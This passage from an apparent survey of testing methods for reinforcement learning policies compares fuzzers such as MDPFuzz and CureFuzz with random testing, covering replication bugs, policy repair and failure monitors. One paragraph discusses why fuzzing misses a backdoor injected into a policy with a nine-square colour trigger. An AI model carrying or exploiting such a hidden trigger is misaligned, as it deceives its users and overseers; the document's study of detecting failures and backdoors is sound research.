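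MDPFuzz represents each distribution by a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of K bell-shaped curves:

p(x) = φ₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + φ_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K).

Here μₖ is the centre of curve k, the covariance Σₖ gives its width and direction, and φₖ is its weight. Pang and colleagues use ten curves in each model. One curve might cover the states of a robot walking on flat ground, and another the states of a robot climbing a step.

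The standard way to fit such a model, expectation-maximisation, goes through all the data again whenever new data arrives. Pang and colleagues avoid this with a method they call DynEM, which stores three running averages for each curve and adjusts them with each new state x. It first calculates w = φN(x; μ, Σ), which is large for curves close to x. It then sets

- G₀ to (1 − γ)G₀ + γw,
- G₁ to (1 − γ)G₁ + γwx,
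- G₂ to (1 − γ)G₂ + γwxxᵀ,

with γ = 0.01. The new centre of the curve is G₁/G₀, and its new covariance is G₂/G₀ − μμᵀ, where μ is the new centre.

Take a single curve over one variable, with centre 0 and variance 1, so that G₀ = 1, G₁ = 0 and G₂ = 1. Suppose the state x = 3 arrives with w = 1. The averages become 1, 0.03 and 1.08, so the centre moves to 0.03 and the variance rises to about 1.08. The density at 3 rises from 0.0044 to 0.0064. A whole run contributes many such updates. In an illustration by Pang and colleagues, a new run has a density of 0.008, just under the threshold of 0.01. The update raises its density to 0.048, so MDPFuzz will no longer count similar runs as new.

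The running averages also give old data steadily less weight. After 100 updates, the earlier data makes up 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) of the average, so a kind of run that was common hours ago can count as new again.

A fixed threshold is awkward for a product of so many terms. If each of the 99 ratios in a 100-step run is 0.95, their product is about 0.006. If each is 1.05, the product is about 125. Small errors in the two models can therefore decide whether a run counts as new. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the released code of MDPFuzz, unlike the published formula, caps every ratio at 1. The cap prevents very large values, but an extra step can then never raise the density, so long runs tend to look new.

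They also found a difference in the updates. The code updates the single-state model using only the first state of a run, and the pair model using only a tenth of the data. The developers told them this was a compromise between speed and accuracy. Results from the released code are therefore evidence about a simplified version of the method.

### One iteration with numbers

Suppose the pool holds three terrains for a walking robot, and every perturbation has size 2. All the numbers in this example are invented.

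| Terrain | Return | Return after perturbation | Sensitivity | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | 270 | 5 | 10% |
| B | 250 | 190 | 30 | 60% |
| C | 300 | 270 | 15 | 30% |

MDPFuzz samples terrain B and replaces a flat stretch with a stump. The robot crosses the new terrain and gets a return of 262, which is higher than the 250 it got on B, so the return condition does not hold.

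To keep the arithmetic short, let the run have only three states, with p(s₀) = 0.20, p(s₁) = 0.10, p(s₀, s₁) = 0.06 and p(s₁, s₂) = 0.01. The density is

d = 0.20 × (0.06 / 0.20) × (0.01 / 0.10) = 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.006.

This density is below the threshold of 0.01, so the new terrain joins the pool as D. MDPFuzz updates its two models, which raises the density of this run to, say, 0.03. It also runs the policy on a perturbed copy of D. The robot earns 222 there, so the sensitivity of D is (262 − 222) / 2 = 20. The sensitivities now add up to 70, so the chances of selection are 7% for A, 43% for B, 21% for C and 29% for D.

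Suppose the next draw is D, and the robot crosses the mutated terrain much as before, with a return of 265 and a density of 0.03. MDPFuzz discards this mutant. It would have kept the mutant if the return had been 240, which is less than 262. If the robot had fallen, MDPFuzz would have recorded a failure.

The loop works best when starting states near a failure have low or unstable returns. Pang and colleagues report a failure in which a CARLA car began at rest, clear of every obstacle. The policy accelerated without turning the wheel, and the car hit a fence five seconds later. Small shifts in the car's position could plausibly have led the search to this case.

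An injected backdoor may have no such neighbours. With the nine-square colour trigger described earlier, a wall with eight correct squares leaves the return unchanged, so neither the return nor the sensitivity shows that the search is one square away from the trigger. The density does not help much either, since almost all of the ten million colour patterns are new.

Kang and colleagues warn that focusing on sensitive states can also trap the search in one promising region. They found that the crashes MDPFuzz produced in CARLA were very similar to one another.

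### Prediction error as a measure of novelty

CureFuzz, the method of He and colleagues, keeps the fuzzing loop but replaces the density with a "curiosity" score. The idea comes from random network distillation, a technique that encourages reinforcement learning agents to explore. CureFuzz creates two small neural networks of the same shape. The target network T has random weights that never change. The predictor network P learns to copy the target's output on every state that the tests visit. The novelty of a state s is the copying error:

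e(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖².

The target's output has no meaning in itself and only gives the predictor something to learn. The predictor learns to copy the target well on kinds of state it has trained on many times, so its error is small on those and large on unfamiliar ones.

CureFuzz measures a run's novelty as the average error over its states, which can hide a brief surprise. If one state in a 300-step run has an error of 1 and the other 299 have errors of 0.01, the average is 0.013. MDPFuzz uses a product instead, so one very unlikely transition can lower the density of the whole run. CureFuzz also scores each state separately, so familiar states in a new order don't count as novel unless the states themselves record what came before.

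CureFuzz selects starting states by an energy score with three parts:

energy = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γq.

Here r is the return, i is the novelty of the run, and α, β and γ are weights. The term q is the distance between the final states of two runs, one from the original starting state and one from a slightly changed copy. He and colleagues call q "robustness", although a high value means that the policy is easily disturbed. A small change to the starting state that sends a robot to a different place therefore raises the energy even if the return stays the same. CureFuzz adds a passing mutant to the pool if its novelty exceeds a threshold or its return is lower than its parent's.

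The score takes little time to calculate. He et al. measured the time each fuzzer spent on its own calculations per iteration. CureFuzz took 0.011 seconds for BipedalWalker and 0.008 seconds for a CARLA policy, while MDPFuzz took 0.97 and 0.855 seconds.

The method tends to find failures in unfamiliar situations. In Cooperative Navigation, a game where three agents must reach landmarks without colliding, CureFuzz found collisions across much of the playing field. Unfamiliar situations may also be unrepresentative. Kang and colleagues describe some of CureFuzz's crashes as highly abnormal and warn that retraining a policy on such cases can make it perform worse in other situations.

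### Stopping runs that resemble earlier ones

MDPFuzz and CureFuzz evaluate a run only after simulating all of it, whereas SeqDivFuzz, a method by Wang and colleagues, evaluates it while the policy is still running. SeqDivFuzz uses a Siamese network, which passes two inputs through identical copies of one network and compares the results. According to Kang and colleagues, it compares the current sequence of states with a sample of reference runs, known as golden sequences, then uses a voting rule to determine whether the run is different enough to continue. If not, SeqDivFuzz stops the episode and moves on to another test case.

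Early stopping saves time only if the comparison takes less time than the simulation it avoids. Two runs can also look alike for 200 steps and then end differently, so a fuzzer that stops familiar-looking runs may miss a late failure, such as a robot walking normally until it trips over the last stump. The method is therefore probably better at finding failures whose runs differ from earlier runs near the start.

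Kang and colleagues' results for BipedalWalker partly fit this expectation. They separately clustered the terrains where the robot fell and its movements before each fall. SeqDivFuzz's failures covered eight clusters of terrain on average but only two clusters of movement, which means the robot fell in similar ways on many kinds of ground.

### Generating test cases with a diffusion model

*Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes G-Model, which generates each test case with a diffusion model instead of mutating a stored starting state. Diffusion models, which are used in many image generators, learn to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. A diffusion model trained on ordinary test cases should produce new ones that the simulator accepts. Li and colleagues then steer the model towards test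 cases that end in unusual final states.

G-Model's novelty score ignores everything before the final state. If two cars hit the same wall at the same speed, but one ran a red light on the way, the score does not distinguish the two runs. The method favours rare outcomes, and Kang and colleagues recommend it for long offline searches for unusual behaviour in complex simulators. Its main overhead is training, because it has to retrain the generator as the search proceeds.

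G-Model also tends towards extreme starting conditions. In Cooperative Navigation, its collisions lay mostly near the edge of the playing field. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports the same tendency and a possible cause. The generator sometimes failed to converge during training and produced test cases outside the permitted range, which the testers moved to the nearest boundary, as Li and colleagues had proposed. Some of the concentration at the edges may therefore come from this repair rather than from a weakness in the policy there.

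### Quality-diversity search

The methods so far define novelty by a general formula, whereas quality-diversity search lets the tester choose which differences matter. Robotics engineers use it to collect many good controllers that solve one task in different ways, such as leaving a maze by different routes. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) instead use it to test one fixed policy. They vary the starting conditions and look for the worst return within each type of behaviour.

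The tester first chooses a behaviour descriptor, usually a pair of numbers that summarise a run. For Lunar Lander, Mazouni and colleagues use the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. For BipedalWalker, they use the robot's distance from the goal and the angle of its body, both averaged over the run. The two numbers determine the run's cell in a 50 × 50 grid.

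An algorithm called MAP-Elites then searches for the lowest-return test case in each cell. In their experiments, it starts with 1,000 random test cases and then runs 4,000 mutants of cases already in the grid. A mutant is added if its cell is empty, and it replaces the case already there if its return is lower. For example, if a cell holds a gentle landing on the left with a return of 120, a new run with the same touchdown position and speed but a return of −40 replaces it. A perfect landing on the right can still enter an empty cell. At the end, the tester uses the oracle to pick out the failures from the grid.

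Novelty Search, a variant, ignores the return and scores a test case by the average distance from its behaviour to the three nearest behaviours. It keeps cases that score high enough. Its results depend heavily on the choice of behaviour descriptors, and with one poorly chosen pair it found about 20% fewer failures than random testing.

Each test needs only a little extra computation, but someone has to design a descriptor for every new task, and the results are diverse only in the ways the descriptor measures. In Lunar Lander, quality-diversity search found failures with many different first touchdowns, but the failures' final states were close together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many places and then slid into the same edge of the landscape.

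In a later article, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues derive a general-purpose descriptor from repeated runs of the same test case with different chance events. This requires no knowledge of the task, but each test takes several episodes.

MDPFuzz sets a failing case aside, while MAP-Elites keeps it in the grid, where its low return makes it hard to displace. MAP-Elites therefore keeps mutating the case, and *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* observed that quality-diversity search concentrates on a failure once it has found one. The search can then explore the area around a known weakness while missing other weaknesses.

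### What the guidance costs per test

Kang and colleagues gave each method 12 hours on the same hardware and counted the tests. Dividing the 12 hours by that count gives the average time per test, including the simulation and the fuzzer's own work.

| Method | BipedalWalker tests | Seconds per test | CARLA tests | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 0.10 | 2,377 | 18.2 |
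| MDPFuzz (updated version) | 359,301 | 0.12 | 1,909 | 22.6 |
| Quality-diversity search | 131,919 | 0.33 | 2,175 | 19.9 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 0.43 | 2,380 | 18.2 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | at most 0.33 | 2,217 | 19.5 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | at most 3.9 | 2,067 | 20.9 |

CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz remove starting states from their pools so strictly that both ran out of cases within eight hours on BipedalWalker. Their figures in that column are therefore based on eight hours instead of twelve. The MDPFuzz in the table is the updated version from Mazouni and Gotlieb's replication, so its speed does not show how long the original density calculation takes.

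How much guidance slows testing depends mostly on the simulator. A CARLA episode takes about 18 seconds, so an extra second of computation makes little difference. On BipedalWalker, where an episode takes about a tenth of a second, SeqDivFuzz's early stopping saved less time than its comparisons took, and random testing completed 60 times as many tests. On a fast simulator, a guided method has to choose much better test cases than random testing does to find as many failures in the same time.

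## Whether coverage guidance finds more failures than random testing

Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz with and without coverage guidance. The full version found between 80 and 164 crashes in 12 hours on each of five decision-making models. The version without coverage guidance kept a mutated starting state only if it lowered the return, and it found far fewer crashes. On the aircraft system ACAS Xu, the two versions found similar numbers of crashes for about four hours. The version without guidance then ran out of starting states and stopped, while the full version found 37 more crashes in the remaining eight hours.

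This experiment did not include random testing, so it could not show whether either version beat it. On BipedalWalker, the robot fell on 129 of MDPFuzz's 6,695 mutated terrains, or 1.9%. Kang and colleagues later tested a policy from the same public collection on random terrains, and it failed on 1.8% of them. The set-ups differ, but the similar rates suggest that the original MDPFuzz may have gained little over random testing on this robot.

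The ACAS Xu result is also odd because the published algorithm never removes starting states from the pool, so an implementation that followed it could not run out of them. If the code discarded used states, coverage guidance may have helped mainly by refilling the pool.

### Bugs in the original code

Mazouni and Gotlieb, with Helge Spieker and Mathieu Acher, reviewed the released code and found several bugs. In Cooperative Navigation, the program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The state changed as the episode ran, so the pool filled with final states, in which the agents had already collided or finished. Mutating those states tends to give very short episodes. During initial sampling, the program also calculated a perturbed starting state for each sensitivity score but never loaded it into the simulator. In BipedalWalker, the check that each mutant differed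 from its parent was switched off, and about 20% of mutations changed nothing.

The original claim depends on the version without coverage, which was missing for every simulator except BipedalWalker. The BipedalWalker baseline still calculated the coverage of each run but ignored the result, which slowed it needlessly. When Mazouni and Gotlieb asked about the missing baselines, the developers suggested building them the same way. The four researchers suspect that the original experiment also used baselines that calculated coverage and ignored it.

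They fixed the bugs, removed the wasted calculations from the baseline and ran each version three times, for 12 hours on most simulators and 24 on CARLA. The version without coverage found more failures in three of the four corrected cases, all except CARLA, partly because it was faster. Outside CARLA, it usually needed less than six hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in twelve. It was also ahead from the start of fuzzing.

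In Cooperative Navigation, MDPFuzz outperformed random testing, as it had in the original paper, only when at least one of the bugs was left unfixed. Mazouni and Gotlieb conclude that the bugs were already present when Pang's team ran its evaluation.

### The algorithm rebuilt from its description

Mazouni and Gotlieb then reimplemented MDPFuzz from the published pseudocode. They tested it on the four original use cases and three new ones: Lunar Lander, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Taxi (collecting and delivering passengers on a grid). Each method got 5,000 tests per run, with five runs for every use case except CARLA, which had three. Because every method ran the same number of tests, the comparison did not penalize slower methods.

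The version without coverage found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in all seven cases, including 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA. These margins are uncertain because the ACAS Xu results varied widely between runs and CARLA had only three runs. Coverage also more than doubled the total running time in every case except CARLA.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes the replication more mildly, saying it shows that the density strategy is effective but slow. However, slowness could not have caused the result in the experiment with equal numbers of tests.

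Poor settings don't seem to explain it either. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried three density thresholds and 20 combinations of the other two parameters, and no single setting was best. The threshold hardly mattered because most densities were either close to zero or very large. More likely, the density rule lets in starting states on which the policy did comfortably well, which makes the near misses less likely to be selected.

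Both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven cases, so guidance by return and sensitivity helped. All three methods tied on Lunar Lander, where only about 0.5% of inputs fail. To find out why, Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the policy on four million evenly spaced starting forces. The failures were concentrated in certain regions, which should have favoured a search that moves towards them, so weak mutations may explain the tie. The experiment was also small for such a low failure rate. Random testing would find about 25 failures in 5,000 tests, give or take five, so a modest advantage would be hard to see in five runs.

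The replication tested only one kind of coverage, and Mazouni and Gotlieb say that others need further research. The main evidence for novelty guidance comes from CureFuzz. When He and colleagues removed its curiosity score, the average number of crashes fell from 295 to about 46 for one CARLA policy and from 658 to 367 on BipedalWalker. CureFuzz also found more crashes than MDPFuzz on all five models. But that comparison used Pang's released code for MDPFuzz and again had no random-testing baseline.

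### Five fuzzers against random testing

In July 2026, Kang and colleagues published a comparison of five fuzzers with random testing. They ran each method for 12 hours on MountainCar, BipedalWalker and CARLA, and repeated every run with five random seeds. They counted a crash only if their validation policy succeeded on the same test case. The table gives the average number of unique crashes, with the share of tests that produced one in brackets.

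| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz (updated version) | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
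| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |

Random testing found more crashes than four of the five fuzzers on MountainCar and BipedalWalker, and more crashes than two of the five on CARLA. Only MDPFuzz found more crashes than random testing in all three environments, by 2% on MountainCar, 49% on BipedalWalker and 85% on CARLA. The CARLA figure is the least certain because the standard deviation of MDPFuzz's crash count there was 55% of the mean.

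Kang and colleagues say they used the updated version of MDPFuzz from the replication because simpler heuristics had beaten the original coverage guidance. It's still unclear whether coverage guidance was on in their tests, because the replication's software, *Replicate of MDPFuzz* on PyPI (the Python package index), can fuzz with or without it.

The winning MDPFuzz was very probably the version without coverage, so its lead is evidence for guidance by return and sensitivity. The best evidence that coverage was off is the speed of the runs on BipedalWalker, where the updated MDPFuzz completed 81% as many tests as random testing. In the replication, coverage more than doubled the running time on this simulator, so with coverage on, MDPFuzz should have completed less than half as many tests as random testing. Kang and colleagues also call the method lightweight and "sensitivity-driven", which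 fits the version without coverage.

The three methods that rely most on novelty (CureFuzz, G-Model and SeqDivFuzz) each found less than a quarter as many crashes as random testing on the two simpler tasks. Their slow calculations explain only part of this shortfall, because a smaller share of their tests failed on BipedalWalker too.

CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes there in each of the five runs, and Kang and colleagues had given each fuzzer 1,000 starting states. This suggests that CureFuzz drops a starting state once it has led to a crash, which would limit the count however long the run lasts. That limit would help to explain why CureFuzz found more failures than MDPFuzz in He and colleagues' experiment (658 against 126) but fewer in this one (1,000 against 11,945).

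### Whether the methods find different failures

Many crashes may come from the same mistake, so Kang and colleagues grouped them into clusters, once by test case (input diversity) and once by what the policy did in the episode (output diversity). The methods hardly differed on MountainCar. The table gives the average number of clusters for the other two tasks. The clustering method needs at least two clusters, so 2.0 is in effect the lowest possible score.

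| Method | BipedalWalker, input | BipedalWalker, output | CARLA, input | CARLA, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz (updated version) | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Quality-diversity search | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

No method did best in every environment. On BipedalWalker, random testing produced almost as many kinds of fall as quality-diversity search, and the gap is well within the variation between runs. On CARLA, the novelty-based methods did better. MDPFuzz found the most crashes there, but they formed only two clusters of behaviour. Similarly, when Mazouni and Gotlieb plotted the failures from their replication for CARLA and Cooperative Navigation, those from the fuzzers were bunched together, while those from random testing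 were widely spread.

The clusters seem to correspond to different kinds of failure. In the BipedalWalker examples that Kang and colleagues inspected, one cluster contained forward falls at low speed and another contained backward falls. However, they showed only two runs from each cluster.

They also recommend combining fuzzers, because different methods found almost entirely different starting states that led to crashes. This is weak evidence if a match requires the same starting state. A BipedalWalker test case consists of 15 continuous numbers, so even two runs of random testing would have almost no starting states in common. The differences in the diversity table are a better argument for combining methods.

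### Repairing a policy with the failures

Developers can also use the failures as training data. Pang and colleagues did this with ACAS Xu, whose networks learned from labelled examples instead of rewards. They labelled the failing runs by hand with actions that would have avoided the collision, then trained the networks further on a mix of these and ordinary runs. In a new 12-hour test, MDPFuzz found 29 crashes, down from 139 before the extra training. The average return on 3,000 ordinary starting states was almost unchanged.

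He and colleagues followed the same procedure with CureFuzz's failures, and CureFuzz then found 55 faults, a drop of 73%. Both experiments tested the repaired policy with the same fuzzer that had supplied the failures, so the drop could partly reflect the policy learning to handle the situations that fuzzer tends to generate. The repair also required knowing the right action at each step, which is much harder for a walking robot than for two aircraft.

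Kang and colleagues repaired the BipedalWalker policy without hand labels. They trained it further on 10,000 steps from failing episodes and 90,000 ordinary steps, weighting each failing step ten times as heavily. They then tested each repaired policy with all six methods. The table gives the change in the number of unique crashes, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Source of the failures used for repair | Retest with the same method | Retest with random testing | Retest with MDPFuzz |
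|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% | −24.5% |
| MDPFuzz (updated version) | −19.5% | −10.7% | −19.5% |
| Quality-diversity search | −41.5% | +15.1% | +30.7% |
| G-Model | −14.1% | +27.6% | +15.3% |
| CureFuzz | 0.0% | +47.8% | +26.1% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | −6.7% |

When each method retested its own repair, quality-diversity search gave the best result, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the variety of failures it found. Retests of one method's repair by another method don't support this. Random testing and MDPFuzz both found more crashes in the policy repaired using quality-diversity search than in the original. Repairs based on random testing, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also reduced the number of failures that quality-diversity search found by 51% to 80%, more than its own repair did.

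Among the fuzzers, only SeqDivFuzz found failures that improved the policy under all six tests when used to repair it, although the gain was just 2% when CureFuzz did the testing. SeqDivFuzz had found only 85 crashes before the repair, so a set of failures doesn't have to be large to be useful. Repairing the policy with CureFuzz's failures made it worse under random testing, probably because many of those failures come from very unusual situations.

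Repair can also introduce new failures. Kang and colleagues used a fixed set of 1,000 random test cases, of which the original policy failed 16. After the repair with MDPFuzz's crashes, it failed 13, including nine it had previously passed, so the repair fixed 12 failures and created nine.

### Predicting failures while the policy runs

Kang and colleagues used the same crashes to train monitors that warn of a failure during an episode. They trained the monitors on 25-step sequences of observations and actions. The failing sequences were the last 25 steps before a fall, and the normal ones came from random points in successful episodes. The monitors were between 93% and 100% accurate, even on crashes from fuzzers not used in their training, and usually raised false alarms on less than 1% of normal sequences.

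Accuracy overstates how well the monitors detect crashes, because 70% of the sequences were normal. The monitor trained on random testing's crashes was 93.17% accurate on CureFuzz's, with false alarms on 0.24% of normal sequences, so almost all of its errors were missed crashes. If crashes made up 30% of the validation data, as they did of the whole dataset, it missed about 22% of them. Monitors trained on crashes from G-Model or SeqDivFuzz were at least 96% accurate on every method's crashes. Unusual failures may thus be more useful for training a monitor than for repairing a policy.

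Even a low rate of false alarms adds up. A 300-step episode contains 12 separate 25-step sequences. If each has a 0.24% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 2.8% of successful episodes would trigger at least one. The robot falls in only 1.6% of random episodes under this policy, so false alarms would outnumber real falls. The experiment also doesn't measure how early the warning comes, and in the last few steps before a fall it may be too late to save the robot.

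### How the test conditions shape the rankings

Several of these rankings could change under other reasonable rules for counting distinct crashes. Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as different if their starting states or trajectories differ. Under this rule, a robot that trips over the same stump from a thousand slightly different starting states adds a thousand unique crashes, which favours methods that run many tests in one area.

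He and colleagues instead divided the state space into a grid and counted the cells that contained a crash. For one CARLA policy, CureFuzz covered 10 cells and MDPFuzz covered 9 when each variable was divided into five intervals. With 100 intervals, CureFuzz covered 89.4 cells and MDPFuzz covered 29.8, so using a finer grid on the same crashes raised CureFuzz's lead from 11% to 200%.

The budget matters as much as the counting rule. If a share h of a method's tests fail and each test takes c seconds, the method finds about Bh/c failures in B seconds. A guided method therefore beats random testing when

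h(guided) / h(random) > c(guided) / c(random).

On BipedalWalker, tests from quality-diversity search failed 3.07 times as often as random tests but took 3.37 times as long, so random testing found slightly more failures in the same time. If the simulator had needed one more second per episode, each guided test would have taken only 1.2 times as long as a random one, and quality-diversity search would have found about two and a half times as many failures as random testing in the same time.

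The ranking of methods can also depend on the length of the run. Kang and colleagues calculated the area under each method's curve of crashes over time, which is larger when crashes are found earlier. By this measure, quality-diversity search beat random testing on both MountainCar and BipedalWalker, although it had found fewer crashes by the end. It must have been ahead for part of the run, so a shorter run could have reversed the order.

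The number of tests that can be run in a given number of hours also depends on the hardware and software. Pang and colleagues ran 6,695 BipedalWalker tests with MDPFuzz in 12 hours, while Kang and colleagues ran more than 50 times as many in the same amount of time.

If a policy fails a random test with probability p, guidance can find at most 1/p times as many failures in the same number of tests. The CARLA policy fails 7.2% of random tests, so its limit is about 14 times as many. Kang and colleagues conclude that guidance becomes critical in complex environments, and the fuzzers did do better relative to random testing on CARLA than on the other two tasks. But failures were most common on CARLA, so their rarity can't explain this. A more likely reason is that CARLA's simulator is slow, so guidance adds only a small fraction to the time each test takes.

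Random testing also did well because failures were plentiful. On BipedalWalker it found one about every five seconds. If the policy failed only once in 100,000 tests, random testing would find about four failures in 12 hours, and a guided method would have far more room to improve on it. Neither comparison includes a policy that fails so rarely. The one that fails least often, for Lunar Lander, fails once in 200 tests.

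## Searching over starting states with backtracking, evolution and failure predictors

A coverage-guided fuzzer uses only the results of tests it has already run to guide its search. If the policy fails once in 100,000 episodes, nearly all of those results are successes, which provide little information for finding failures. Other methods choose starting states using additional information, such as dead ends in the environment, failures recorded during training, or a person's judgement of which situations are hard.

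### Backtracking to find dangerous states

Tappler and colleagues first solve the task without the policy, using a depth-first search in the simulator. The search tries one action after another. When it reaches an unsafe state, it goes back a step and tries a different action. If every action from a state leads to a dead end, it goes back further. Once it reaches a goal state, the path without the dead ends becomes the reference run. Boundary states are those on the reference run from which the search also entered a dead end. The task can still be solved from them, but a wrong action may lead to failure.

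In a small example, the search moves from state 0 to state 1, finds only dead ends in states 2 to 5, and returns to state 1. It continues to states 6 and 7, fails in states 8 and 9, and reaches the goal in state 10. The reference run is 0, 1, 6, 7, 10, and the boundary states are 1 and 7.

Because an action can have several outcomes, the search repeats each one

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

times, where p is the probability of the rarest outcome and c is the desired confidence of seeing it. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, this gives 22 repetitions of every action in every state. For an outcome with a probability of 1% and a confidence of 95%, it gives about 300.

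To test the policy, Tappler and colleagues replay the reference run up to a boundary state and then let the policy take over. The policy fails if it reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. In a second set of tests, the policy takes over slightly before or after the boundary. In a third, they go back k steps and try every sequence of k actions before the policy takes over. This requires |A|ᵏ tests per boundary state, where |A| is the number of actions.

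They applied the method to policies that play Super Mario Bros. The policy with the most moves available failed in about 38% of the tests at boundary states, and one that could only run and jump to the right failed in 10%. Handing over control slightly earlier or later exposed failures that the tests at the exact boundary had missed. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training had taken several days on a computing cluster.

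These percentages measure how well a policy escapes danger, not how often it gets into danger. The search steered Mario to the edge of each pit, and the policy might never have gone there by itself. The tests also follow a single route through the level.

The published algorithm can also mistake a harmless state for a dangerous one. It never revisits a state on its current path, so in a maze it would treat a cul-de-sac as dangerous even though a player could walk back out. Finally, the search needs a short list of actions to try, so the tester would have to create one for a walking robot that can apply any force to each joint.

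### Evolving configurations towards low return

Genetic search, which does not need a solution to the task, runs the policy on a population of random configurations and gives those with lower returns higher fitness scores. It then combines parameters from the fittest configurations, changes some parameters at random and tests the offspring, repeating this for several generations.

The fitness score can also include a predicted fault. STARLA, the white-box method described earlier, predicts failures with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. According to *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, STARLA uses the forest's predicted probability as its fitness score, so any gaps in the forest's training data also affect the search.

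In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) applied genetic search to teams of policies that share a reward. They tested these teams on Simple Spread, where agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding, and Speaker Listener, where one agent has to tell another which landmark to approach. Each generation had 200 configurations and each run had a budget of 1,000, so a run covered only about five generations, the first of them random.

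They also tried a filter called DisQ, which decides whether a configuration is worth running. Each agent's highest Q-value is the return it expects. Agents that share a reward should expect similar returns, so DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ |max Qᵢ(s) − max Qⱼ(s)|.

It runs a configuration only if D exceeds a threshold, set at the 90th percentile of 25 calibration episodes. In one selected case with two agents, the gap D was 9.57, above the threshold of 6.79. The agents' expected return was about −95, and their actual return was −107.

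The table shows the percentage of executed episodes that failed. An episode counts as a failure if its return is as low as those of the worst 5% of random episodes for the same team. Random testing therefore has a failure rate of about 5% by definition, and even an excellent team would have episodes that count as failures.

| Task and training | Random testing | Genetic search | Genetic search with DisQ |
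|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, separate networks | 5.0% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, shared network | 5.0% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Simple Spread, 4 agents, shared network | 5.0% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Simple Spread, 6 agents, shared network | 5.0% | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared network | 5.2% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

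Genetic search helped in four of these six cases. It had no effect in Knight Wizard Zombies, a game in which two agents fight off zombies, probably because of noise. The search controlled only the agents' starting positions, and the simulator resampled the rest of the starting state for every run. Those positions accounted for 0.4% of the variation in return in this game and 7% in two-agent Simple Spread. A configuration may therefore have a low return by chance, in which case its offspring will do no worse than average.

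DisQ runs fewer episodes but does not always find more failures. In Speaker Listener with separate networks, it found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while genetic search alone found 2,691 in 25,000. The filter is therefore most useful when each episode takes a lot of time or compute. It also misses many failures because it checks only the starting state. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, 22% of failures had a large gap at the start, 60% developed one later and 18% never had one. DisQ also needs accurate Q-values. On some partly trained teams, random testing found fewer failures with the filter than without it.

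A low return doesn't prove that the agents failed to coordinate. In the same two-agent game, agents collided in 48% of failed episodes and 22% of the others, so about half the failures involved no collision. Gross and colleagues therefore claim only to find low returns, not coordination failures.

### Learning from weaker versions of a policy

Return is a poor guide to finding failures when a policy almost always succeeds. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that would have fallen only two or three times in as many episodes as it was trained on, too few to train a model that predicts falls. Earlier versions of the policy fell much more often, so the team trained a failure predictor on those falls instead.

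The predictor is a neural network, f(x, θ), that estimates the probability of failure from starting state x. The input θ describes the version of the policy, including how long it had trained and how much random exploration it was using. To find a failure, the method draws a batch of random starting states, runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats with a new batch until the policy fails. Drawing new batches keeps the method from repeatedly testing one starting state whose failure probability the predictor overestimates.

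A simplified case explains how a predictor can work without examples from the final policy. Suppose that

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ),

where g is the difficulty of the starting state and h is the weakness of the policy. Weak policies provide plenty of failures from which to learn g. The network may estimate h badly for the final policy, but that error multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The search uses only the order.

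Testing with the predictor found a humanoid failure after a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For a simulated racing car, the medians were 5 and 1,000. The humanoid search took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting states that had led to failures in training. For the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. One of the five humanoid policies had learned to handle all of those starting states but still failed on others.

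The predictor can also help to estimate the failure rate, which the share of failures in an ordinary search does not measure. The method accepts a random starting state x with probability √f(x), so it tests dangerous states more often. It then corrects for this by giving each failure a weight of 1/√f(x):

failure rate ≈ Z × (1/T) × Σ cₜ / √f(xₜ).

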